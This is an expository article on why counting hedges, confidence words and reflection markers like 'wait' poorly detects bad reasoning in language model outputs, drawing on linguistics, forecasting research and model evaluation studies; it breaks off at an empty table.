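# Why hedges, confidence words and style are poor detectors of bad reasoning in AI model outputs

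## What lexical detectors of poor reasoning are and how they are scored

A lexical detector is a rule that uses only a text's wording to score the quality of its reasoning. It may count hedges such as "perhaps", confidence words such as "clearly" or interruptions such as "wait", without checking the argument. People apply such rules informally when they read the output of a large language model, and researchers write them into software, because counting words is much easier than checking an argument.

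A model asked whether 91 is a prime number might answer, "I think 91 is probably not prime. It appears to be 7 times 13, and a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself." It might instead answer, "91 is definitely not prime. Its digits add up to 10, and a number whose digits add up to 10 is clearly never prime." Both answers reach the right conclusion, but only the hedged one proves it. The confident answer relies on a false rule, since 19 is prime and its digits also add up to 10.

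A program that counts hedges finds three in the valid answer ("I think", "probably", "appears") and none in the broken one, so it flags the wrong text. A program that flags confidence words instead gets this pair right, but it would get the pair wrong if someone swapped the adverbs, even though neither argument would have changed.

### The cues, and which way they point

Lexical detectors of poor reasoning look for words, phrases or stylistic habits that a program can count without understanding the argument. The most familiar of these cues are hedges, which weaken commitment to a claim ("might", "probably"), and boosters, which strengthen it ("clearly", "definitely"). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the idea from linguistics, where a hedge signals how committed a speaker is to the truth of a statement, though speakers also hedge for politeness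 and other reasons.

Reflection markers are words and phrases that signal a second look at a step, such as "wait", "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". They appear mostly in reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before the answer the user reads. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of where models get their "wait" from, counts the word's occurrences per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes as single units). The remaining category is general style, which covers a text's length, its polish and how early its verdict appears.

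Researchers do not agree on which way these cues point. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) includes a detector called Regex-Count, which adds up occurrences of "wait", "but", "alternatively", "let me check" and similar phrases in a trace. A high count stands for an uncertain model, and the count then helps to decide which training questions need a human-supplied answer. In Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, the sign is reversed. They train models to infer explanations from evidence, and they list the density of hedging among seven measures of how well a trace does this, so that more hedging reads as better reasoning. (They also chose their training rewards partly because a model could not easily inflate them by hedging or by writing at length, which suggests some wariness about the cue.)

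### Building a small detector

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, publish a complete recipe. They wanted to measure how confident models sound when they judge everyday moral disputes from Reddit, not to catch bad reasoning, but the steps carry over.

The hedges on the word list are forms of "seem" and "appear", plus "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". The boosters are "clearly", "obviously" and five adverbs like "definitely". "Reasonable" and two similar words were considered as hedges but dropped after a manual check of 200 occurrences found no hedges. About two thirds were flat assertions ("Your reaction is reasonable"), and the rest called somebody's feelings reasonable.

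Not everyone defines hedges the same way. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) counts "might" as a hedge but classes "likely" as "qualified", together with plain statements. Its two raters at first agreed only moderately on these labels, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They reached 1.0 after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Since trained readers needed a second pass to agree, a word list is unlikely to settle what counts as a hedge.

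No word list can cover every hedge. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether an AI rewrite has dropped the "someone said" or the "probably" from a claim, and tests its word lists on sentences that other researchers had annotated. There are few ways to say "not", and adding three terms to the negation list raised the share of negations it found from 88% to 94%, after which no further candidate met the rule for inclusion. The same procedure raised the share of hedges found from 47% to 66% before stalling. Kwon had earlier written some hedged and attributed phrasings that the list missed and added forty terms to catch them. This raised the share found among those phrasings from 25% to 92%, but the share found in a new set of similar phrasings was 14%.

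A language model can find hedges in place of a fixed word list. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompts a model to extract hedge phrases such as "almost certain" and "doubt that". Kwon found that asking a model about each sentence raised the share of hedges detected from 62% to 79%, with almost no increase in false positives. Better detection of hedges still doesn't link them to the quality of the reasoning.

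The program must then match whole words, or it will find "may" inside "maybe" and count one hedge twice. It usually ignores capitalization, so it counts the month of May as a hedge. To catch "appears" and "appeared", it counts any word that begins with "appear", which also includes "appearance".

Detectors need a rule for negation, because "not clearly" doesn't signal confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cancel a match if one of the three words before it is "not", "no", "never" or something similar. "Not clearly" is then not counted, although it is arguably a hedge. Their description also doesn't limit those three words to the same sentence. In the first answer about 91, the words "not prime. It" come right before "appears", so the rule would cancel a real hedge because of the "not" in the previous sentence.

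The program then turns matches into a rate, since a long text collects more of every word. Hedges per sentence will do. With "I think" added to the list, the valid answer about 91 has three hedges in two sentences, or 1.5 per sentence, and 1.0 once the negation rule has misfired. The broken answer scores 0. van Nuenen and Sachdeva use a net figure instead:

Net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

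Both answers are 24 words long. The broken one contains two boosters and scores +8.3. The valid one scores −4.2 because only "probably" counts; "I think" is not on the published list.

The last step is to choose a threshold. A rule that flags any text with at least one hedge per sentence flags the valid answer and passes the broken one. The threshold can matter more than the word list. In the same study, a reasoning trace counted as rushed if the first phrase that took a side came early. When "early" meant the first 15% of the text, 8.9% of traces qualified. When it meant the first third of the text after the opening summary of the dispute, 58.2% did.

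Even a carefully built matcher makes two kinds of error, and *Smart Picks in the Dark* gives a mathematical example of each. Regex-Count adds a point for the "but" in "x is positive but less than 1", although the sentence revises nothing. It can also miss a real revision, as when the model writes that a result violates a constraint and restarts the derivation from the boundary condition without using any listed word. Adding words to the list catches more real revisions but tends to produce more false matches.

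### Which text the detector reads

A detector can read the reasoning trace, the answer, or both, and the choice affects its count. Salimi and colleagues have their models put the trace and the answer in separate tags, and judge the quality of reasoning from the trace and correctness from the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that expressed uncertainty fell from trace to explanation by 31% in QwQ-32B and 34% in DeepSeek R1, but by only 3% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A threshold tuned on traces would therefore pass far too many explanations from some models and about the right number from others.

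A model's use of these words also depends on its training, which developers carry out in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and it picks up their hedges. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the international scientific report of that name, describes improvements as coming increasingly from refinement after the initial training. For mathematics the score is often just 1 or 0, as in *Smart Picks in the Dark*, where a response gets 1 if its final answer matches the key. Such a score doesn't directly depend on the wording of the trace, but training can still make "wait" more or less common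 without anyone intending it.

### Scoring a detector on 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. Hedges appear in 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and a detector flags every answer that contains a hedge. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

| | Wrong | Right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (flagged) | 80 | 160 | 240 |
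| No hedge (passed) | 120 | 640 | 760 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, which here is 80 of 200, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake, which is 160 of 800, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 2, meaning the cue is twice as common in bad cases as in good ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cue carries no information.

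Even with a ratio of 2, only 80 of the 240 flagged answers are wrong, or one in three, because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one before anyone looks at the wording. A hedge doubles the odds that an answer is wrong from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a probability of one in three. The absence of a hedge is even weaker evidence that an answer is right. Of the 760 answers that pass, 120 are wrong, which is 16%, compared with 20% of all answers.

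Accuracy alone does not show any of this. The detector classifies 720 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 800 correctly and catch no errors.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many answers are wrong. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the hedging rates stayed the same, there would be 200 correct flags and 100 false ones, so two flags in three would be correct. If only 20 answers were wrong, about one flag in 25 would be correct. According to MedCalc's *ROC curves*, a guide for users of medical statistics software, this share depends heavily on how common the bad cases are, while hit rates and likelihood ratios do not. A claim that most flagged answers were wrong therefore means little without knowing how many of all the answers were wrong.

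Most detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and each threshold on that score yields its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold (*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, 2004). The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the detector in one number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, showed that this area is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

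For the invented detector, a random wrong answer has a hedge and a random right answer has none in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. In another 56% of pairs, both answers have a hedge or neither does, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. Sadi and colleagues, working with five real models and human raters, found a slightly lower AUROC of 0.56, with hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

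People often confuse detection with calibration, which is the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often its claims are right. In the invented example, hedged answers are right 67% of the time and unhedged ones 84% of the time. If readers took a hedge to mean "about two chances in three" and a plain statement to mean "about five in six", the model would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet two flags in three would still be false. The same answers would be overconfident if readers took plain statements as certain.

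Expressed confidence also differs from internal confidence, which is how strongly a model favors an answer regardless of its wording. A model can write "definitely" in every response to a question even when the responses contradict each other. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the model's token probabilities, or by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 responses to each of 200 disputes and measured how much the verdicts varied.

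### Correlation with error and detection of poor reasoning

The calculation above used an answer key to label wrong answers as bad, so nobody had to read an argument. It can support the claim that wrong answers contain a cue more often than right ones. To show that the cue detects poor reasoning, we would need to find broken or unsupported steps more often in texts that contain it than in texts that do not. These are different claims because a correct answer can be badly reasoned, like the assured answer about 91, and a model can reason without fault from a false fact and end up wrong.

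The choice of label changes the score even when the detector and texts stay the same. Suppose that 100 of the 800 right answers rest on broken arguments, and that 20 of those 100 contain a hedge, the same rate as in the other right answers. Suppose also that all 200 wrong answers are badly reasoned, an assumption that favors the detector. The detector then flags 100 of the 300 badly reasoned answers, so its hit rate drops from 40% to 33%. The false-alarm rate stays at 20%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.67.

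The second kind of label requires someone to read the reasoning. van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this for moral disputes, which have no answer key. Human raters, and then a language model working from their examples, marked whether each trace contained a serious test of its conclusion, under instructions that a bare "maybe" did not count. Of the three models compared, QwQ-32B hedged the most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words, but had the lowest share of traces with a serious test, at 14.0% against 50.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Treating hedging as a sign of careful reasoning would therefore have ranked QwQ-32B first instead of last. Treating it as a sign of weak reasoning would have been right about QwQ-32B, but three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and without an answer key we can't tell whether hedging was associated with errors.

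## What hedges and certainty words do in human language

The study of hedges in linguistics began with questions about categories rather than doubt. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) studied sentences that are neither plainly true nor plainly false, such as "A penguin is a bird." He started from experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who asked people to rank animals by how closely they matched their ideal of a bird. Robins came first, then eagles, then chickens, ducks and geese, then penguins and pelicans, and finally bats. Lakoff argued that if being a bird were a yes-or-no matter, people would have balked at the task or answered at random. He concluded that category membership is a matter of degree, and so is the truth of a sentence that asserts it.

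He described these degrees using fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. He roughly estimated that an American man of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3, and a man of 6 feet 3 inches is tall to degree 1. Hedges change these numbers. "Very" lowers most of them, so the man of 5 feet 7 is very tall only to degree 0.1. "Sort of" raises the low and middle values but reduces the highest ones to zero, so a chicken is sort of a bird, but a robin isn't, because it is fully a bird.

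Lakoff defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his list includes "very", "really" and "literally" as well as "sort of" and "roughly". A hedge need not express doubt. Someone who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may have no doubts about what a penguin is. Swapping one hedge for another that sounds about equally careful can also make a true sentence false. Lakoff thought it true that Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker but false that he was one "strictly speaking", because "technically" concerns only the formal definition, while "strictly speaking" also takes in his religious and ethical views.

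Varttala (2001), in *Hedging in Scientifically Oriented Discourse*, observes that most later researchers kept only the "fuzzier" half of this definition, and that attention shifted from categories to how speakers use hedges with each other. He found no agreed definition. Some linguists call much the same words "downtoners" or "understatements", and others study them under headings such as vagueness, mitigation or indirectness. Anyone who writes a word list for a detector therefore takes a side in this disagreement, usually without saying so.

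### Changing the claim or the commitment

*On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982) studied how doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to each other. It found a great deal of uncertainty about the medicine itself, not only about emotional and ethical questions. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* cites this work for a rate of one hedge every fifteen seconds.

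Prince and her colleagues distinguished approximators, which change the claim, from shields, which change how strongly the speaker commits to it. *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, gives their examples of an approximator ("His feet were sort of blue") and a shield ("I think his feet were blue").

A doctor who writes "The drug lowered his blood pressure by about 10 points" is using an approximator, a hedge that makes a claim less exact. Her claim is still true if the pressure fell by 9, and she may be completely sure of it. If she writes "I think the drug lowered his blood pressure by 10 points", she is using a shield. The claim about the drug is exact, but she is telling the reader not to rely on it fully. A program that counts hedges finds one in each sentence, though she expresses doubt only in the second.

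The distinction is harder to make in real text. *Hedging* quotes the linguist John Skelton's objection that it "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract". If the doctor writes that the drug lowered the pressure "somewhat", she may have measured a small drop or she may be unsure there was any drop, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

Van Elswyk shows that whether "I think" works as a hedge depends on the question under discussion. If a colleague asks a doctor what lowered a patient's blood pressure, "I think the drug did" is a weakened answer about the drug. If the colleague asks what she *thinks* lowered it, the same words are a full-strength answer about her opinion. A program that reads one sentence at a time can't distinguish the two uses. This matters for language models because users often ask them what they think.

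Philosophers also disagree about what hedging is for. On one view, it protects the speaker's reputation, because nobody can hold a hedged claim against her. Van Elswyk objects that listeners would then gain nothing from hedges and would have good reason to suspect deception whenever they heard one, so the practice would die out. On his account, a plain statement signals that the speaker knows what she is saying, and a hedge cancels that signal, which alerts the listener to a risk. This gives us reason to expect hedges in general to carry some information about doubt, but not to trust any particular hedge, because his account allows speakers to use hedges for other purposes. In one of his examples, someone hedges everything just to mock a friend who hedges too much.

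### Precision, self-protection and courtesy in science

A single hedge in a scientific paper can serve several purposes. In *Writing without conviction?*, the applied linguist Ken Hyland analyzed 26 molecular biology articles and argued that researchers hedge to state claims precisely, to guard against opposition and to show deference to colleagues' views.

Suppose three researchers each write, "The drug may have lowered his blood pressure." The first writes "may" because the patient also stopped eating salt that week, which leaves two explanations open. The second has ruled out every other explanation and is sure of the result, but she writes "may" so that she has room to retreat if a referee dislikes it. The third is just as sure, but a senior colleague has published the opposite view, and she writes "may" to disagree without saying that he is wrong. Only the first researcher is expressing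 doubt, and that doubt comes from good reasoning, since it rests on noticing a second explanation.

Writers can also sound surer than they are. A sociologist whom Hyland interviewed in *Disciplines and Discourses* said, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say." A biologist, by contrast, said people in his field discourage each other from committing themselves too strongly, because it might keep a paper from publication. If both write this way, readers won't see the sociologist's doubts and may think the biologist is unsure of claims he firmly believes.

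Hyland also counted hedges and boosters in 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight fields. He checked each match in context to confirm that it was acting as a hedge or booster, a step that simple detectors skip. The last column below shows net stance, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva define as boosters minus hedges per 100 words, calculated from Hyland's averages.

| Field | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words | Net stance |
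|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | −1.29 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | −0.88 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | −1.18 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | −0.96 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | −0.97 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | −0.36 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | −0.64 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | −0.32 |

Marketing papers hedge about two and a half times as often as mechanical engineering papers. A detector that flagged anything above 15 hedges per 1,000 words would flag the average marketing paper and pass the average engineering paper, however well either was argued. Hyland attributes the difference to researchers in the humanities and social sciences having less control over their variables and fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim, so they have to argue more openly with their readers, using both hedges and boosters (words that express certainty). Philosophy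 papers rank second for hedges and first for boosters. Subtracting boosters from hedges makes them look slightly more confident than biology papers, which hedge much less.

Some of the gap between fields is convention, and some may well reflect real differences in how certain the results are. The counts alone don't show how much each contributes.

Conventions for hedging also differ between languages and cultures. *Hedging* describes a study by Crismore, Markkanen and Steffensen (1993) of argumentative writing by university students, in which Finns used more hedges than Americans, and Finnish men used more than Finnish women. The second result does not fit Robin Lakoff's 1975 claim that hedging is typical of women's speech. Other researchers have tied hedging to low social status, and Janet Holmes found that women often used hedges to show solidarity with the listener rather than to express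 uncertainty. A threshold for hedging fitted to American essays would flag too many Finnish ones, although nothing in the comparison suggests that the Finns reasoned worse.

### Finding hedges automatically

A detector has to find hedges before anyone can interpret them, and finding them is difficult. The best-known test is a competition that Farkas, Vincze and colleagues organized for a conference on computational language learning and described in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (2010). Programs from twenty-three teams had to find the sentences that linguists had marked by hand as uncertain in biology papers and Wikipedia paragraphs. In a further task on biology papers, the programs had to mark the exact words that each hedge affects, known as its scope.

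The organizers ranked entries by F-score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the same thing as the hit rate) and is high only when both are. These are the best entries in each task:

| Task | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biology | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | 72.0 | 51.7 | 60.2 |
| Scope of hedges, biology | 59.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 |

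In the biology papers, 790 of 5,003 test sentences were uncertain, which implies that the best program wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. It was therefore about 30 times as likely to flag an uncertain sentence as any other sentence, a likelihood ratio of about 30. The best Wikipedia program had a ratio between 8 and 9 and missed almost half of the uncertain sentences.

Doing well on one kind of text also didn't guarantee doing well on the other. The team that won on biology scored 55.0 on Wikipedia, below several others, and the Wikipedia winner came nineteenth of 24 entries on biology. Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedges in biology papers follow fairly simple patterns, so looking at the words around each one helps, while the Wikipedia cues are too varied for that.

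The two tasks also defined their cues differently. In the biology papers, the cues were mostly familiar ones, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely". For Wikipedia, the annotators marked "weasel words", which give the impression of saying something important while staying vague or leaving out a source. "Some people claim" is typical, but the list also includes "widely", "legendary", "clearly" and "obviously". An editor has good reason to mistrust "clearly" in an encyclopedia, where it may stand in for a missing reference. But this means the same word can count as a sign of uncertainty in this dataset and as a booster in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. Farkas and colleagues add that none of these words is a weasel word in every context.

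Scope matters because a hedge rarely covers a whole sentence. One of the annotated examples reads, "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis." The thickening is a fact and only the diagnosis is in doubt. Neither "raises" nor "question" is a hedge by itself, so a list of single words would miss the cue, and a program that found it could still apply it to the wrong half of the sentence. The score of 57.3 probably understates how useful the programs were, because an answer with one extra comma counted as wrong. But a detector that only counts hedges doesn't identify scope at all, so it can't distinguish an argument with a doubtful conclusion from one with a doubtful aside.

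### How likely "likely" is

When a writer does use a hedge to express doubt, the reader still has to work out how much doubt the writer has. Van Elswyk points out that some hedges have a fixed order of strength. Whatever is probable is also possible, so "possibly" can be weaker than "probably". But the reader can't tell from that order how much weaker it is.

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An official US intelligence estimate in 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance, and he was surprised to learn that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance of an attack to an 80 percent chance.

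Kent wanted to solve the problem by imposing set numerical ranges for probability words. On his scale, "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6.

In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Thomas Wallsten and colleagues measured what people mean by probability phrases. They used fuzzy sets, as Lakoff did for tall men. For each person and phrase, they drew a curve showing how well the phrase describes each probability, such as 50% or 60%. Each person's judgments were reasonably consistent, but the curves for a single phrase differed a good deal from one person to the next, and many covered a wide range of probabilities.

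Whether a writer's hedges are calibrated therefore depends on the reader. If 65% of the events that a forecaster calls "likely" happen, she is well calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 65% and overconfident for one who takes it to mean 85%. A detector that assigns "likely" a fixed probability measures calibration only for readers who interpret the word the same way.

### Whether careful thinkers hedge less

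Hedging doesn't seem to be a mark of poor thought in human writing. The few relevant studies suggest that people who think well hedge more than people who think badly, although none of them tests exactly this.

Forecasters often explain their predictions in writing, and events later show who was right, so researchers can compare hedging with accuracy. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) compared the comments of more and less accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public prediction site. The more accurate forecasters expressed more uncertainty. The researchers also found that a program could predict a forecaster's skill from language alone, but it used many features of the text, not just hedges.

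In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues found that the best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations and tried to reconcile them in their written explanations. They also made more use of comparison classes, asking how often similar events had happened before. Training and teamwork that improved people's accuracy also shifted their explanations toward these patterns.

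I would expect this kind of thinking to produce hedges as a by-product.

"Sanctions might fail" and "Sanctions might fail, but they worked in two of five similar cases" contain the same hedge, but only the second gives evidence. A hedge count treats them alike, so it can rise with skill across a large group of forecasters and still be a poor guide to any single explanation. Forecasting questions also rarely have certain answers, so good forecasters have uncertainty to express. A link between hedging and skill in forecasting doesn't imply that a good mathematician would hedge more than a bad one when asked whether 91 is prime.

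Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented the data for many of his papers. In *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, Markowitz and Hancock (2014) compared 24 of his fraudulent papers with 25 of his genuine ones and found more words expressing certainty in the fraudulent set. Stapel was the first author of all 49, so differences between writers can't explain the result as they might in a comparison across fields or countries.

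The effect was modest. Using several features of the language together, the researchers classified 35 of the 49 papers correctly (about 71%), while always guessing "genuine" would have been right for 25. They misclassified the other 14 even though they had thousands of words of text for each paper and a known author to compare against. Fraud is also different from bad reasoning, because an argument from invented numbers can be valid. Three junior researchers exposed Stapel in 2011 after becoming suspicious of his data, not his wording.

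## How well the words separate right answers from wrong ones

Researchers can give a language model thousands of questions with known answers and count how often hedges accompany its mistakes. These counts measure how well hedges detect wrong answers, not poor reasoning.

### Hedges in answers

Sadi and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two Gemma models. Each model got every question twice, once in full and once without a key detail, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompts never asked how sure the model was, so any hedges were unprompted.

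The models attempted 1,169 answers, and the published error rates imply that about 518 were wrong. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Without considering the wording, the odds that an answer is wrong are 518 to 651, or about 0.80. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1.77 for a hedged answer, or a 64% probability that it is wrong. This matches the 64.0% that Sadi and colleagues reported.

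A hedge was therefore evidence of an error, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and 40.2% of the answers without a hedge were wrong. This is why the AUROC was only 0.56. The share of wrong answers with a hedge also varied between models, at 39% for Gemma 4 31B and only 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The incomplete questions gave the models a good reason to hedge, because they had to guess who or what each question was about. The error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. But the share of wrong answers that contained a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be chance, while the share of right answers that contained one doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The likelihood ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.7, so a hedge was weaker evidence of an error on the incomplete questions. Almost half of the unhedged answers to these questions were wrong. The models mentioned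 the missing context or said what they had assumed in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

The two raters in this study had to score the hedges again before they agreed, and their final labels may still not match what an ordinary reader notices. They had also marked many replies as wrong when the model had only asked for a missing detail ("I'm not sure which team you're referring to"), so before the analysis the researchers reclassified 247 replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer. Without that correction, a program that counts "I'm not sure" as a hedge would have got credit for catching an error when the model had only asked a sensible question.

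Hedges were even worse at signalling errors in a test of specialist knowledge. For *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) put 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging to each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. In the 5,460 free-text answers, hedging words such as "maybe" had no reliable relationship with errors.

The three proprietary models correctly answered more than 92% of questions about tissue relaxation and image contrast, but fewer than 30% of questions about operating GE scanners. If they had hedged more on the scanner questions, hedges would probably have been more common in wrong answers. One possible reason they didn't is that a strong but wrong association can produce an answer that reads just like a correct one. For example, when asked about GE's version of a technique called parallel imaging, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "GRAPPA", a prominent term from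 the wider field, instead of GE's own term, "ARC".

Radau ran the hedging analysis after seeing the main results. Another language model graded the answers, and some of its grades are wrong. It disagreed with a human on 14 of 136 answers, nearly always by rejecting one that the human accepted. Mistakes at that rate would weaken a strong link between hedges and errors but would not hide it. The prompts also told the models to assume a particular GE scanner for questions about GE equipment. This removed one legitimate reason to hedge and cut the share of replies that hedged about the context from 1.7% to 0.07%.

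### Hedges in reasoning traces

A trace is usually much longer than an answer, so a detector has more words to count. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025 that newer ones have since superseded. The models solved about 70% of the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test, but only about 9% of the 2,088 open-ended questions the study used from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test covering many fields.

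For each trace, the researchers calculated a hedging rate, the share of sentences that contained at least one hedge from a fixed list. More hedging went with lower accuracy in all four combinations of model and test, but only weakly:

| Test | Model | Correlation with accuracy | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.14 | 0.59 |
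| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The last column roughly converts the correlations so that they can be compared with the other results in this section. The conversion assumes that hedging rates follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A correlation shrinks when one outcome is rare, and few answers on Humanity's Last Exam were right, so the −0.10 there represents about as much separation as the −0.14 on Omni-MATH. The −0.04 could easily be due to chance.

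The list may have weakened the results because it includes "should", "would", "rather" and "essentially", which often express no doubt. In "7 times 13 should give 91", for example, "should" may introduce the result expected from a check.

The typical hedging rate was about 10% of sentences on Omni-MATH and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, so no single threshold would suit both. Differences in question difficulty could also explain the correlations within each test, as Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge.

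They then used the data to choose the words. For each common word, they divided the accuracy of the traces that contained it by the average accuracy on that test. "Guess" averaged 0.67 across the four combinations, meaning that traces with the word were right about two thirds as often as the average trace. "Stuck" averaged 0.70, "hard" 0.72 and "probably" 0.77. These words are plausible signs of trouble, but "position" and "call", which express no doubt, both averaged 0.79, almost the same as "probably".

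At the other end of the ranking, "equation", "solve", "therefore" and "coefficient" appeared to go with higher accuracy. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues call this an artefact, because the models did better on mathematics than on most other subjects in Humanity's Last Exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 10% of the mathematics questions right and 5% of the chemistry questions. A trace that contains "equation" is more likely to be about mathematics, so it is more likely to be right even if the word has nothing to do with the quality of the argument. "Position" may be the same effect in reverse, if it turns up mostly in kinds of problem that the models do worse on.

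Even so, a simple rule beat the models' own confidence estimates. The rule marked an answer as wrong if its trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. It scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence percentage that the model reported scored 0.065 and 0.085. The comparison somewhat favors the word rule, because the researchers picked the words using the same two tests.

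Reflection markers such as "wait" are hard to interpret because a word count doesn't distinguish between their different uses. In *Oops, Wait* (2026), "wait" was common in both right and wrong traces. It tended to introduce an alternative before a jump in the probability of the answer and a double check after one.

### Detectors that learn their own words

A program can also learn which words accompany mistakes from examples marked right or wrong. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, tried this on transcripts of mathematics lessons. They asked GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to label what teachers were doing, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasons, and to explain each label. They then compared the 30,300 resulting labels with labels from trained educators. The explanations are short justifications rather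 than full reasoning traces.

Tentative words such as "might" and "could" were more common in explanations of wrong labels than in explanations of right ones. The best of five classifiers, given only the explanation, correctly judged whether the label was right 81.1% of the time. Always giving the more common verdict would have scored about 54%, based on the classifier's precision and recall, so the words carried a lot of information.

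Most of that information may not have come from hedges. The classifier used up to 3,227 different words, and many of the useful ones were specific to the task. For example, "verbatim" was a good sign when the label was "restating", because restating means repeating a student's words exactly. An explanation that says the teacher "rephrased" something doesn't fit that definition. A classifier that learns this is using part of the argument's content, so we can't infer much from its success about whether hedges or confidence words would work by themselves.

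The example of hedging that Ahtisham and colleagues give contains a "might" that expresses no doubt about the model's label. In its explanation of a wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying "the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues take this "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it is part of the classroom idea that the model is reporting. The same sentence contains "because", which the study found more often in explanations of correct labels, and the explanation they contrast it with has no "because".

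Errors by o3 and GPT-5 were the easiest to detect, and errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were the hardest, perhaps because its wrong explanations read more like its right ones.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, show how much the subject matters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right from surface features of the language in the trace. They tested it with three small models on mathematics word problems (MathQA), medical licensing questions (MedQA) and elementary science questions (OpenBookQA), using 500 questions from each. These are the AUROCs for the models before any further training:

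| Model | MathQA | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
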